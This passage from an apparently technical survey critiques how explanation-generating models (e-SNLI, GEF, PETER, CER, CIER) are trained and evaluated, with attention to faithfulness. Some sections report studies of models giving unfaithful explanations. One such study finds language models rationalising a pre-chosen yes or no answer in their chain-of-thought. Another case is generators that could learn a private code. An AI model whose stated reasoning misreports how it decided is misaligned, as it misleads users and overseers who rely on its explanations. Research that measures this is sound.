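ExplainThenPredict with attention was a little over two points less accurate than PredictAndExplain, but its share of correct explanations was nearly twice as high. This improvement may not be due to the new order, because several other things changed as well. Camburu and colleagues selected ExplainThenPredict for low perplexity rather than label accuracy, and they used a larger generator. Attention accounts for about half of the improvement, and they did not report a version of PredictAndExplain with it. The improvement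 without attention is also uncertain, because with around 80 graded explanations per model, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

They conclude that when ExplainThenPredict gets a label right, we can be more confident that it did so for the right reasons. The table gives some reason to doubt this. Even in the best version, explanations for correctly labeled examples earned less than two thirds of the available credit, so the second network sometimes recovered the right label from text that was wrong or incomplete.

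In one example, the premise has three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis has them putting out a fire inside it. The version without attention generated the explanation that firemen "putting out of a subway station" doesn't imply that they are putting out a fire. Camburu and colleagues gave this garbled sentence no credit, but the second network still correctly predicted neutral from it. The words "doesn't imply" were probably enough for that prediction, because workers often used them for neutral pairs.

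In ExplainThenPredict, unlike in PredictAndExplain, the label depends on the generated explanation. But it may depend on the explanation's form rather than the reason it states, and the generator may in effect select a label first and then produce a sentence that signals it.

### Can a shortcut produce a correct explanation?

A classifier can often guess an SNLI label from the hypothesis alone. To test whether explanations can be written the same way, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to generate an explanation from the hypothesis and another, with the same encoder, to predict the label from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the label network got 66 labels right, while the explanations scored 6.83 out of 100. Camburu and colleagues conclude that relying on such shortcuts is about ten times harder for explanations than for labels.

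This comparison exaggerates the difference, because explanations are harder to get right than labels even with the premise. With both sentences, PredictAndExplain got 80 labels right and earned about 28 points for explanations (34.68% of 80). Removing the premise therefore reduced correct labels by about a sixth and correct explanations by about three quarters. The gap is still large, so a correct explanation is good evidence that the *generator* used the premise.

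It is much weaker evidence about the classifier, which may still have relied on a cue such as the word "friends". High accuracy doesn't rule this out, because *Reading Why* (2026) reports 77.79% accuracy on e-SNLI for a model that ignores word order, only about six points below PredictAndExplain.

If learning to explain made classifiers use better reasons, they should improve on pairs where the shortcuts fail. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested this with six pretrained language models in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They trained each model with and without e-SNLI explanations, then tested it on pairs that included ones a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong. Explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust when training data was scarce. With more data, explanations made every BART and GPT-2 model except BART-large worse on the pairs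 where shortcuts fail, and results for the T5 models were mixed. Training a classifier to write human-like reasons evidently does not ensure that it uses them.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

If a model relies on the fact stated in an explanation such as "Snowboarding is done outside", its explanations shouldn't contradict that fact when the hypothesis changes slightly. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019) searched for such contradictions in ExplainThenPredict with attention, the model with the best explanations.

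Testing hypotheses at random would be slow, so they worked backwards from the contradiction they wanted. They first trained a reverse network that takes a premise and an explanation and produces a hypothesis that might have led to it. This network recovered the exact original hypothesis for 32.78% of test pairs. The search then had four steps:

1. Take an explanation that the model has generated, and list statements that contradict it. Simple rules do this by deleting "not" or by moving the key words into a template typical of another label. "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "not every dog is animal", for example.
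2. Give each contradictory statement to the reverse network, along with the original premise, to get a new hypothesis.
3. Run the original model on the premise and the new hypothesis.
4. Count a success if the model's new explanation exactly matches a statement on the list.

One premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow", the model predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For "The guy is outside", it predicted contradiction and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

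The search started from the 9,824 test pairs and found 1,044 contradictions, 540 of them distinct. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the distinct ones by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.51% of the number of test pairs.

This figure does not measure how often a user would run into a contradiction. Camburu and colleagues found none when they read the explanations for the first 50 test pairs, all 16 explanations that mentioned snowboarding, and a sample of 20 that mentioned women. However, the search requires an exact match with a short list of crude sentences, so it misses any contradiction worded differently.

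### What a contradiction proves

Camburu and colleagues explain that a pair of contradictory explanations means either that at least one explanation misreports the model's decision, or that the decision process was faulty for at least one input. They give the example of a model that answers questions about a photograph of a dog. It answers that there is an animal in the photograph because there is a dog, but that there is no husky because there is no dog. The model may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second, in which case both explanations would be faithful.

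Contradictions between explanations should still lower confidence that they are faithful. Faithful explanations can contradict each other only when the model relies on opposite claims for different inputs, whereas unfaithful ones can do so even when the model's decisions are stable. How much confidence should fall depends on how erratic the decisions are likely to be.

Erratic decisions explain the snowboarder example well. ExplainThenPredict computes the label only from the text of its explanation, so it predicted "contradiction" because of the sentence denying that snowboarding is done outside, or because of some of the words in it. That sentence may be a fairly accurate report of the last step. But the pair disproves the natural reading of the first explanation, that the model treats snowboarding as an outdoor activity in general. A user who relied on that reading would have mispredicted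 the second label.

A generator can easily be consistent without being faithful. If it wrote "a woman is a person" for every input, it would never contradict itself. In *Cross-Examiner*, Villa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system that questions a language model about its own explanations, and they also say that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness.

### Stronger attacks and attempted remedies

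In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) built a faster attack. It also adds negations and uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, to replace words with antonyms or unrelated nouns. They tried both attacks on WT5-base, a T5 model that writes labels and explanations together. The original attack took ten days and succeeded on 2.19% of e-SNLI test pairs, while the new one took 40 minutes and succeeded on 12.88%. A low success rate may therefore be due more to the attack than to the model.

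Models with higher-rated explanations did not reliably produce fewer contradictions. On e-SNLI, NILE had higher human ratings than WT5-base and a much lower attack success rate (3.13%). On a set of commonsense questions, WT5-base had higher ratings than CAGE, but attacks on it succeeded more than twice as often (0.95% versus 0.42%).

To reduce contradictions, Jang and colleagues added relevant ConceptNet facts to the input, such as that a dirt bike is a motorcycle. The attack's success rate on e-SNLI fell from 3.13% to 2.42% for NILE and from 12.88% to 11.45% for WT5-base, though the drop for WT5-base was not statistically significant. This approach treats contradictions as a result of missing factual knowledge. It might make the explanations more factually accurate without making them describe more accurately how the model chose its label.

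In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) report related behaviour in general-purpose language models. They asked models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and looked for models that gave the same answer to both, with reasoning that supported it each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, used the hemispheres to argue that a river in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked the reverse, it often said no again, this time arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

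The share of pairs with a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, both now old models. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards yes or no and then rationalise the answer. They could partly detect this leaning inside the models before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that a change in wording might change which facts a model recalls, in which case the reasoning could be genuine both times.

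Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, tried to train a model to answer related questions consistently with its explanations. If a model explains that sparrows can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. They had other language models write related questions, with answers that followed from the first explanation, and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on them. They then measured how often its answers to related questions matched what a reader would expect, using a language model as the reader. The rate rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used for training, and from 76.1% to 79.4% on seven others.

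Some of this improvement came from more precise explanations, and some came from the model changing its answers to the related questions while the explanation stayed the same. This training can therefore make an explanation a better guide to the model by changing the model's behaviour to fit it, even if the explanation did not describe that behaviour before training.

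## Checking the explanation with a second classifier in product reviews

The Generative Explanation Framework (GEF), which Liu and colleagues published in final form in 2019, added a comparison between the explanation and the label that PredictAndExplain's loss lacked. A second classifier predicts the label from the generated explanation, and the loss grows when its prediction differs from the first classifier's. Liu and colleagues tested GEF on ratings of electronic products and airline flights.

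They started from the observation that a reviewer may first list a product's strengths and weaknesses and then settle on an overall rating. High quality, high practicality and a low price would explain a rating of "good" but not "bad", so an explanation has to fit the rating that the classifier predicted.

### Three probabilities for the true rating

An encoder turns the review into a vector. From this vector, the predictor computes a probability for each possible rating, and the generator produces the explanation. The generators for birds and sentence pairs also received a label, but this generator receives only the vector. Under the plain joint loss, therefore, only the shared encoder connects the explanation to the prediction.

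The additional classifier, C, predicts the rating from an explanation alone. Liu and colleagues train it in advance on human explanations, much as Hendricks and colleagues trained their sentence classifier for birds. For each training review, they then compute three probabilities, all for the true rating:

- $p_{\text{pred}}$ is the predictor's probability, given the review.
- $p_{\text{gold}}$ is C's probability, given the human explanation.
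- $p_{\text{classified}}$ is C's probability, given the generated explanation.

The explanation factor is

$$EF = |p_{\text{classified}} - p_{\text{gold}}| + |p_{\text{classified}} - p_{\text{pred}}|$$

The first difference is meant to tie the generated explanation to the human one. If C classifies a product as good based on "Great performance", it should do the same for "Excellent performance". The second is meant to tie the generated explanation to the prediction. If the predictor rates a product as good but C classifies it as bad based on the explanation, the factor should rise. Liu and colleagues also describe the second difference as measuring how relevant the explanation is to the original review.

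They multiply the factor by the joint loss to get what they call the minimum risk training loss, and add the joint loss again:

$$L_{\text{final}} = L_{\text{joint}} + L_{\text{joint}} \times EF = L_{\text{joint}}\,(1 + EF)$$

Suppose $p_{\text{classified}}$ is 0.5, $p_{\text{gold}}$ is 0.8, $p_{\text{pred}}$ is 0.6 and the joint loss is 3. The factor is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, the risk term is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the final loss is 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. Since the factor ranges from 0 to 2, the final loss is between one and three times the joint loss.

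The absolute values penalise differences in both directions. Liu and colleagues borrowed their text generator from *MojiTalk* (Zhou and Wang, 2017), which trains a network to write Twitter replies that express a chosen emoji. A frozen classifier scores the generated reply and the human reply, and training encourages generated replies that score higher than the human one. GEF would penalise generated text for scoring higher. If C gives the true rating a probability of 0.3 from the human comments and 0.9 from the generated ones, the factor rises by 0.6. This is a sensible precaution, given that the bird system's sentence classifier identified the species far more often from generated sentences than from human ones.

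### Bad explanations with a small factor

The factor is zero whenever the three probabilities are equal, even if all of them are low. If each is 0.1, the risk term disappears, although the label loss of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 still pushes the predictor towards the right rating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a risk term near zero does not guarantee good explanations, so they add the joint loss separately. A zero is arguably reasonable when the generated and human comments are both vague, but a vague generated comment can also get a zero when the human comment is specific and C has misread it.

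A more serious problem is that the factor uses only the probabilities assigned to the true rating. Suppose the true rating is 3 stars. The predictor assigns a probability of 0.1 to 3 stars and 0.9 to 5 stars, while C, given the generated comments, assigns 0.1 to 3 stars and 0.9 to 1 star. The second difference is |0.1 − 0.1| = 0, so the factor counts a five-star prediction and a one-star explanation as agreeing perfectly.

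Something similar happens in the paper's own illustration, which has four classes. The review says that a product is cheap but too heavy, and the true class is 2. The human comments are "cheap", "heavy" and "worthy to buy", and the generated ones are "pricy", "heavy" and "just good". The three networks give these probabilities:

| Source | Class 1 | Class 2 (true) | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
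| Predictor, from the review | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C, from the generated comments | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C, from the human comments | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The predictor favours class 4 and C favours class 1, but the factor is only |0.2 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.2. The word "pricy" also contradicts the review.

Replacing the generated comments with the human ones would not even lower the factor. In that case $p_{\text{classified}}$ would be 0.3, and the factor would be 0 + 0.2, which is the same as before. This follows from the triangle inequality:

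$$|p_{\text{classified}} - p_{\text{gold}}| + |p_{\text{classified}} - p_{\text{pred}}| \;\ge\; |p_{\text{gold}} - p_{\text{pred}}|$$

The two sides are equal whenever $p_{\text{classified}}$ lies between the other two probabilities. In that range, reducing one difference increases the other by the same amount, so the factor stays constant and gives the generator no training signal to change the text. In the earlier example, raising $p_{\text{classified}}$ from 0.5 to 0.6 halves the factor to 0.2, but raising it further to 0.8 leaves the factor at 0.2.

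These two problems have simple remedies. A loss could compare the full probability distributions instead of one entry from each, and weight the two differences unequally so they no longer cancel.

The link to the review is harder to repair. C never sees the review, which enters the factor only through $p_{\text{pred}}$, a single number. Comments about a camera would do just as well for a television if C drew the same rating from them. Only the explanation loss discourages such a mistake. (An algorithm in the 2018 version by Liu and colleagues does list the encoder's vector among C's inputs, but the equations do not, and the 2019 version omits the algorithm.)

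### A risk term without an average

Liu and colleagues took the name "minimum risk training" from machine translation and headline writing, where it means something different. In *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015), the risk for a source sentence *x* is the average loss over the translations that the network might produce:

$$R = \sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\, \Delta(y, y^*)$$

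Here $y^*$ is the human translation, and Δ measures how far a candidate *y* is from it, for example as the negative of its BLEU score. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. If the network gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the risk is −0.50. If the probabilities shift toward the best candidate, to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the risk falls to −0.83. Training therefore makes the network give better outputs higher probability.

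As with the bird reward, training does not need the derivative of Δ and estimates the average from sampled sentences. Shen and colleagues use about 100 samples.

Liu and colleagues cite *Neural Headline Generation with Sentence-wise Optimization* (Ayana, Shen and colleagues, 2016), which later used the method, also with 100 samples. On one set of news articles, the method raised the score for single-word overlap with human headlines from 24.92 to 30.41, though the network was trained on that same measure.

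GEF replaces the expectation with the joint loss and the distance with the explanation factor, then multiplies the two. This multiplies the factor for a generated explanation by a loss on the human-written one, without weighting the generated explanation by its probability. A standard risk term would average the factor over many sampled explanations and teach the generator to favour those with a small factor.

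The effect of this can be seen in the gradient, which has two parts under the product rule:

$$\nabla L_{\text{final}} = (1 + EF)\,\nabla L_{\text{joint}} + L_{\text{joint}}\,\nabla EF$$

The first part trains the network on the same labels and human explanations as the plain joint loss, but gives extra weight to reviews where the three probabilities disagree. Only the second part could teach the generator to write explanations that change C's output. This requires the gradient to pass from C through the generated words to the generator, which is difficult because words are discrete and can't change by small amounts.

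Liu and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. Their formula for C multiplies the explanation by a matrix, as if it were a vector of numbers rather than a sequence of words. The paper's code repository, *Generative Explanation Framework for Text Classification* (Liu, Yin and Wang), links to the datasets but contains no training code.

One possible method appears in *Explaining Question Answering Models through Text Generation* (Latcinnik and Berant, 2020). There, a generator writes a few words about a question, and a classifier uses them to choose an answer. The system adds random noise to the generator's score for each vocabulary word and passes the highest-scoring word to the classifier. When it computes the gradient, however, it pretends that it passed on a smooth mixture of all the words, with softmax weights. This is the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. It gives a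 usable gradient, though only an approximate one. (*Explanation as a Defense of Recommendation* (2021) uses a related technique to match a recommender's text to its predicted rating.)

With a working gradient, the generator may learn a private code, a risk that Latcinnik and Berant warn of and that Hendricks and colleagues also wanted to avoid. The question-answering system had no human explanations as targets, and when it was trained with a very simple classifier that rewarded similarity to the answer, 78% of the words in its five-word outputs were repetitions. Extra loss terms cut this to 14%, while accuracy fell from 52.8% to 50.7%. GEF's explanation loss should offer some protection because it trains the generator to write text that resembles human comments.

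If no gradient passes through the words in GEF, the second part of the gradient can still reach the predictor through $p_{\text{pred}}$, with an odd result. Take the earlier example again, with a final loss of 4.2, and lower $p_{\text{pred}}$ from 0.6 to 0.5 without changing the explanation. The label loss rises from 0.51 to 0.69, which brings the joint loss to 3.18. But the factor falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the final loss becomes

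$$3.18 \times 1.3 \approx 4.14$$

The network has reduced its loss by becoming less confident in the correct rating. The incentive to do this grows with the explanation loss, because the factor is multiplied by the joint loss, and Liu and colleagues report that the explanation loss is larger than the label loss for text. Such training might make predictions agree better with explanations, but it would do so by changing the predictions to fit the explanations.

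### Results on electronics and flights

The PCMag dataset has 13,648 reviews, each with three short comments and a rating from 1 to 5 in half-star steps. Liu and colleagues kept 1,356 reviews for testing. Their base model here is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a generator that also receives a random vector to produce varied text. During training, this vector comes from a network that receives the human comment as input, but at test time it comes from one that does not. If the explanations that C scores in training are generated from the first kind of vector, they contain information from the human comment, and the factor will look better in training than in use.

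The second dataset, Skytrax, has 27,095 airline reviews with overall ratings from 1 to 10. The "explanations" are five numbers, the passenger's ratings for seat comfort, cabin staff, food, in-flight environment and ticket value. The generator only has to predict a score from 0 to 5 for each, so the system could avoid the problem of sampled words by passing C the probabilities for each score. The base models are an LSTM and a CNN (convolutional neural network), which detects short patterns of neighbouring words.

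| Dataset and base model | Test reviews | Base accuracy (%) | With GEF (%) | C on human explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCMag, CVAE | 1,356 | 42.58 | 43.67 | 46.73 |
| Skytrax, LSTM | 2,709 | 38.06 | 39.20 | 45.00 |
| Skytrax, CNN | 2,709 | 37.06 | 39.02 | 45.00 |

The improvement on PCMag amounts to about 15 more correct ratings. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every such score. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, it is

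$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4367 \times 0.5633}{1356}} \approx 0.0135$$

The standard error is therefore about 1.35 percentage points for each accuracy and about 1.9 for the difference between them. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.6 to +4.8 points, so the test does not show that GEF improves accuracy.

This calculation treats the two results as independent, although both models rated the same reviews. A paired comparison, which Miller prefers, would usually be more precise, but the paper does not give the results for individual reviews that it requires. A net gain of 15 would be statistically significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most about 58 of the 1,356 reviews. That seems unlikely for two separately trained models that are both wrong more than half the time.

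The Skytrax improvements of 1.14 and 1.96 points are not significant under the unpaired test either, since the standard error of each difference is about 1.3. All three differences are improvements, which is somewhat better evidence than any one alone. Liu and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, though, so some of the improvement could be due to luck in training.

The framework uses C to judge explanations, so C's accuracy matters. C predicted 46.73% of the PCMag ratings correctly from human comments, while always guessing 4 stars would be right for about 35% of the dataset. When C predicts the wrong rating, the probability it assigns to the correct one, $p_{\text{gold}}$, is at most 0.5. This happens for more than half of the test reviews, and for those the framework would count an explanation as good if it left C equally unsure.

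C predicted ratings from three short comments better than the base model did from the full review, as Liu and colleagues had wanted. They take this as evidence that C imitates how people judge products. A simpler possibility is that three short comments are easier for these networks to process than a review of up to 70 sentences. C also has a different architecture from the CVAE, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the comments.

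### Better match with human comments

GEF also brought the generated text closer to the human text. On PCMag, BLEU-1, which counts only single words, rose from 36.1 to 40.1 for positive comments, from 33.3 to 35.9 for negative ones and from 30.0 to 33.2 for neutral ones. BLEU-4, the usual version, rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points but stayed below 3 for all three types. On Skytrax, GEF improved the accuracy of all five sub-ratings with both base models, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. The largest gain was for the CNN's seat ratings, from 46.22% to 49.80%.

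These gains are more consistent than the gains in overall accuracy, but they do not establish that the comparison with the prediction caused them. The final loss gives some reviews up to three times the weight of others, and this alone might have helped the generator. Liu and colleagues did not test the comparison and the weighting separately. Shuffling the explanation factors among the reviews would be another useful control, because it would keep the same weights but break their connection to the explanations.

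To test that connection more directly, Liu and colleagues hired crowdworkers to compare comments from the CVAE with and without GEF for 100 products, with five workers for each. The workers preferred GEF's comments in 51.37% of judgements, preferred the base model's in 42.38%, and called the rest ties. If all 500 judgements were independent, the difference of 9 points would have a standard error of 4.3 and would just reach significance. (The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 500, though they do out of 512.)

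Five judgements of the same pair of texts are unlikely to be independent. Miller treats related items as clusters, and the standard error grows with the correlation within each cluster. A correlation of only about 0.03 between judgements of the same product would make the result insignificant. If the five workers always agreed, there would effectively be only 100 judgements, and the standard error would be 9.6 points.

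The test is also limited because both models had rated all 100 products correctly. For these products, any explanation that matches the true rating also matches the predicted rating. The test therefore doesn't cover explanations for wrong predictions, which make up more than half of the model's output on PCMag and are the best cases for checking whether the text follows the prediction.

The sample outputs show that the loss does little to keep explanations accurate. For one television, the positive comments include "Good black levels" and the negative ones "Mediocre black levels". For a monitor, GEF generated "very affordable" where the human reviewer had listed "expensive" as a drawback. The strengths listed for a desktop computer included an "adjustable bulb". C could still predict a suitable rating from each of these comments, because its only input is the generated text.

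### Pros and cons as explanations

None of the experiments tests faithfulness. A generator can learn to list a product's merits and faults regardless of what determines the predicted rating. Suppose the predictor relies mostly on the reviewer's enthusiasm in the closing sentences. The generator could still list a sharp screen and a short battery life, and C could predict the same rating from that list. The explanation factor would be small even though the screen and battery had little effect on the prediction.

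The same applies to the Skytrax sub-ratings. Liu and colleagues observe that the model's predicted sub-ratings rise and fall with the overall rating. For a flight with an overall rating of 2, for instance, it predicted 2 for seats, food, environment and value, and 1 for staff. A network that derived all six ratings from only the general tone of a review would show the same pattern.

A counterfactual test could distinguish these cases. An experimenter could rewrite only the part of a review that complains about the seats and run the model again. If the predicted seat rating rose from 2 to 4 but the predicted overall rating didn't change, the seats would be a poor explanation of the overall rating, even if the original sub-ratings closely matched the passenger's.

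## Matching recommendation text to the predicted rating and the item's features

GEF predicts a rating from a finished review, whereas a recommender system has to predict how someone will rate a hotel or film they have not yet tried. Many recommenders also generate a sentence to justify the prediction, and researchers usually train them on sentences from the reviews users later wrote. Reviews are plentiful and free, but they give the user's reasons for a rating, which may differ from the factors behind the recommender's prediction.

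### Three losses in PETER

*Personalized Transformer for Explainable Recommendation* (Li, Zhang and Chen, 2021) introduced PETER, a small network that many later researchers have built on or tried to outperform. Its basic version takes only a user ID and an item ID. It learns a vector for each ID and uses the two vectors to predict a rating and write a sentence.

The training data are hotel reviews from TripAdvisor, film and television reviews from Amazon, and restaurant reviews from Yelp. The gold rationale is a sentence of about 13 words taken from the user's review, such as "beautiful lobby and nice bar". For a user *u*, an item *i*, a true rating *r*, a predicted rating $\hat r$ and a gold sentence $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the three losses are

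$$L_r = (r - \hat r)^2$$

$$L_e = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, u, i)$$

$$L_c = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid u, i)$$

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, $L_e + L_c + 0.1\,L_r$, averaged over the reviews. $L_r$ is the label loss for a numerical rating, and $L_e$ is the usual explanation loss. For the context prediction loss, $L_c$, the network predicts the words of the sentence, in any order, from the user and item alone.

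Li and colleagues added the third term because an ordinary transformer, the type of network PETER is based on, generated nearly the same sentence for everyone. On Yelp, only 1% of its sentences were unique. Each ID appears far less often than a common word, so the network learned to ignore the IDs. It can do this and still reduce the explanation loss, since "the rooms were" already narrows down the next word whoever the guest is. In context prediction, the network doesn't see those earlier words. It can then predict better than general word frequencies would allow only by learning from the IDs, for example that reviews of this hotel tend to mention the pool.

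With the third term, 13% of PETER's sentences for Yelp and 8% for TripAdvisor were unique, so the text was still very repetitive. For one guest who had written about spacious rooms and a large tub, PETER instead generated praise for the pool and the gym.

Li and colleagues also retrained PETER on TripAdvisor, removing one loss at a time. Without context prediction, the share of unique sentences fell from 8% to 1%, while the typical rating error fell from 0.81 to 0.80 stars. Without the rating loss, the rating error rose to 3.23 stars, which made the predictions useless, yet BLEU-4 rose from 1.11 to 1.15. The generator evidently did not need a working rating predictor to write its usual sentences. Context prediction ties the text to the user and the item, but none of the three losses compares the text with the predicted rating.

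### How often the text contradicts the rating

In *The Problem of Coherence in Natural Language Explanations of Recommendations*, Raczyński, Lango and Stefanowski (2023) read a sample of explanations from PETER+, a version of PETER that also receives a feature word such as "rooms". PETER+ sometimes predicted the lowest possible rating for a film but generated the explanation "the cast is very good".

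To measure the problem, two annotators judged whether each sentence agreed with its rating, rounded to a whole star. Text for a five-star rating had to be purely positive, and text for a one-star rating purely negative. Two-star and four-star ratings allowed a minor opposing point, marked by a word like "slightly". For three stars, the annotators accepted mixed or neutral sentences, including ones that expressed no opinion. After discussing their early disagreements, the annotators agreed on 96% of a trial set.

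They then judged 200 sentences per dataset from each of three sources: PETER+, a new model called CER, and the reviewers. They compared the reviewers' sentences with the true ratings.

| Source of the sentence | Yelp (% coherent) | Amazon (% coherent) | TripAdvisor (% coherent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PETER+ | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| CER | 68.0 | 63.5 | 89.0 |
| Reviewers | 73.5 | 70.0 | 74.0 |

PETER+'s explanations contradicted its predicted ratings in up to 40% of cases. Even the sentences taken from human reviews contradicted the reviewers' ratings in 26% to 30% of cases. A guest who gives a hotel two stars may still praise the staff, and the software that built the datasets may have chosen that praise as the explanation. If a network imitated this data perfectly, its explanations would contradict the rating as often as the reviewers' sentences did.

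Both models beat the reviewers on TripAdvisor, but the mostly high ratings there may help explain why. Raczyński and colleagues note that the models rarely predict low ratings, and a recommender that always predicts a high rating and writes positive text will seldom contradict itself.

CER is PETER+ with a fourth loss. A small additional network predicts a second rating, $\hat r_E$, from the vectors at the explanation's word positions, and the loss penalises its distance from the first:

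$$L_{\text{coh}} = (\hat r - \hat r_E)^2$$

This avoids a flaw in GEF's explanation factor, which could count a five-star prediction and a one-star explanation as perfect agreement. Here the penalty for that pair would be 16.

However, the fourth loss may have little effect on the words CER generates. According to the paper's formulas, the word positions contain the reviewer's sentence during training, so the loss is not computed on text that CER has written. The vectors at those positions can also include information from the user and item IDs, so the network could reduce the loss by storing the predicted rating in those vectors, without choosing different words.

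The measured gains in coherence were small. Averaged over the three datasets, CER's sentences were judged coherent 4.3 percentage points more often than PETER+'s, with a standard error of about 2.5 if we treat the two samples as independent. Raczyński and colleagues also trained a classifier on the human judgements and applied it to the full test sets. By this measure, CER's coherence rate was 1.3 points higher on Yelp and 0.3 higher on Amazon, but 1.3 lower on TripAdvisor. The extra loss did not worsen the rating predictions.

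### Rewarding text that carries information

Counting agreements gives credit for constant praise. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Explanations for Recommendation with Rating and Feature via Maximizing Mutual Information*, use a measure that does not. The mutual information between a rating *R* and an explanation *E* is the amount by which reading the explanation reduces uncertainty about the rating:

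$$I(R;E) = H(R) - H(R \mid E)$$

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a recommender predicts a high rating for 90% of restaurants and a low one for the rest. The entropy of its ratings is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits. If it always writes "good food and good service", the text matches the rating 90% of the time but has zero mutual information with it, because the text is the same for both groups. If it instead writes a complaint for every low-rated restaurant and no others, the mutual information is the full 0.47 bits.

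Text that complained about exactly the high-rated items would also have high mutual information with the rating, because mutual information measures only whether the text depends on the rating, not whether its sentiment matches. Zhao and colleagues therefore need a check on sentiment as well.

Nobody can compute this quantity exactly, since it would require the probability of every possible sentence. Zhao and colleagues estimate it with a network *T* that scores pairs of a rating and a sentence, using the bound

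$$I(R;E) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{true pairs}}\big[T(R,E)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled pairs}}\big[\exp T(R,E)\big]$$

A true pair is a rating with its own explanation, and a shuffled pair is a rating with an explanation from another pair. As *T* is trained to increase the right-hand side, it learns to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones, which is possible only if the text contains information about the rating.

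Zhao and colleagues take a generator already trained on reviews and fine-tune it by policy gradient, the same approach as REINFORCE in the bird system. The total reward for a generated sentence is

$$\pi = \pi_{\text{MI}} + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{KL}} + \beta\,\pi_{\text{entropy}}$$

The first term is the estimated mutual information. The second is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned generator's word probabilities have moved from the original generator's. The third rewards the generator for spreading its probability over many words. If the generator also predicts the ratings, as PETER does, training also keeps the generator's original losses to help keep those predictions accurate.

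The Yelp ablation shows why the extra terms are necessary. It uses Att2Seq, an older generator that writes a review for a given rating. The second column gives the mutual information as a fraction of the rating's entropy, and the third gives how often a sentiment classifier recovered the exact star rating from the text.

| Reward | Information about the rating | Sentiment accuracy (%) | BLEU-4 | Sample output |
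|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Att2Seq) | 0.31 | 51.58 | 0.81 | – |
| MI | 1.00 | 85.11 | 0.49 | "Food awesome food amazing amazing delicious delicious" |
| MI and KL | 0.69 | 77.81 | 0.32 | "Amazing food" |
| MI, KL and entropy | 0.94 | 81.84 | 0.69 | "The food is amazing and the service is top notch" |

With mutual information as the only reward, the generator repeated whatever words signalled the rating. The KL term stopped the repetition but favoured very short sentences, because they can differ less from what the original generator would write. The entropy term made the sentences longer again.

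Att2Seq does not predict ratings, so Zhao and colleagues gave it the true ones, and its score of 0.94 does not measure agreement with a recommender's predictions. PETER is the better test because it generates text to explain the ratings it predicts. On Yelp, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.61 and its sentiment accuracy from 51.88% to 76.78%, while BLEU-4 fell from 0.75 to 0.66. These gains are much larger than CER's, and the sentiment accuracy rules out a reversed code.

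For item features, Zhao and colleagues replace the rating in the reward with a feature word. On Yelp, this raised the share of sentences from the generator ApRef2Seq that mentioned the assigned feature from 34.31% to 85.12%. Mentioning a feature is easy, though. Another system reached 88.45% by using the feature as its opening prompt, and it often wrote sentences like "The food is good."

The assigned feature also has little to do with the predicted rating, because a separate formula chooses it without using the rating predictor. The formula picks from the 50 most popular features, based on how often the user's reviews mention each one and how often and how favourably the item's reviews mention it. The reward does make the text more specific.

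In one test, 25 people read explanations for two restaurants and chose the better one. When the ratings were four stars apart, they picked the higher-rated restaurant 93.5% of the time with the fine-tuned Att2Seq, 51.35% with the original model, and 63.41% with sentences from real reviews. This is close to a test of simulatability, and label leakage probably accounts for much of the success, since a phrase like "Amazing food" reveals the rating without giving much of a reason for it.

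### Language models that see the rating first

A simpler approach is to give the generator the predicted rating. *Coherency Improved Explainable Recommendation via Large Language Model* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes CIER, which fine-tunes the language model LLaMA2-7B to predict a probability for each star rating. CIER then averages the model's vectors for the words "1" to "5", weighted by those probabilities, and inserts the result into the prompt for the explanation. The text can therefore reflect an uncertain prediction, such as one divided between four stars and five.

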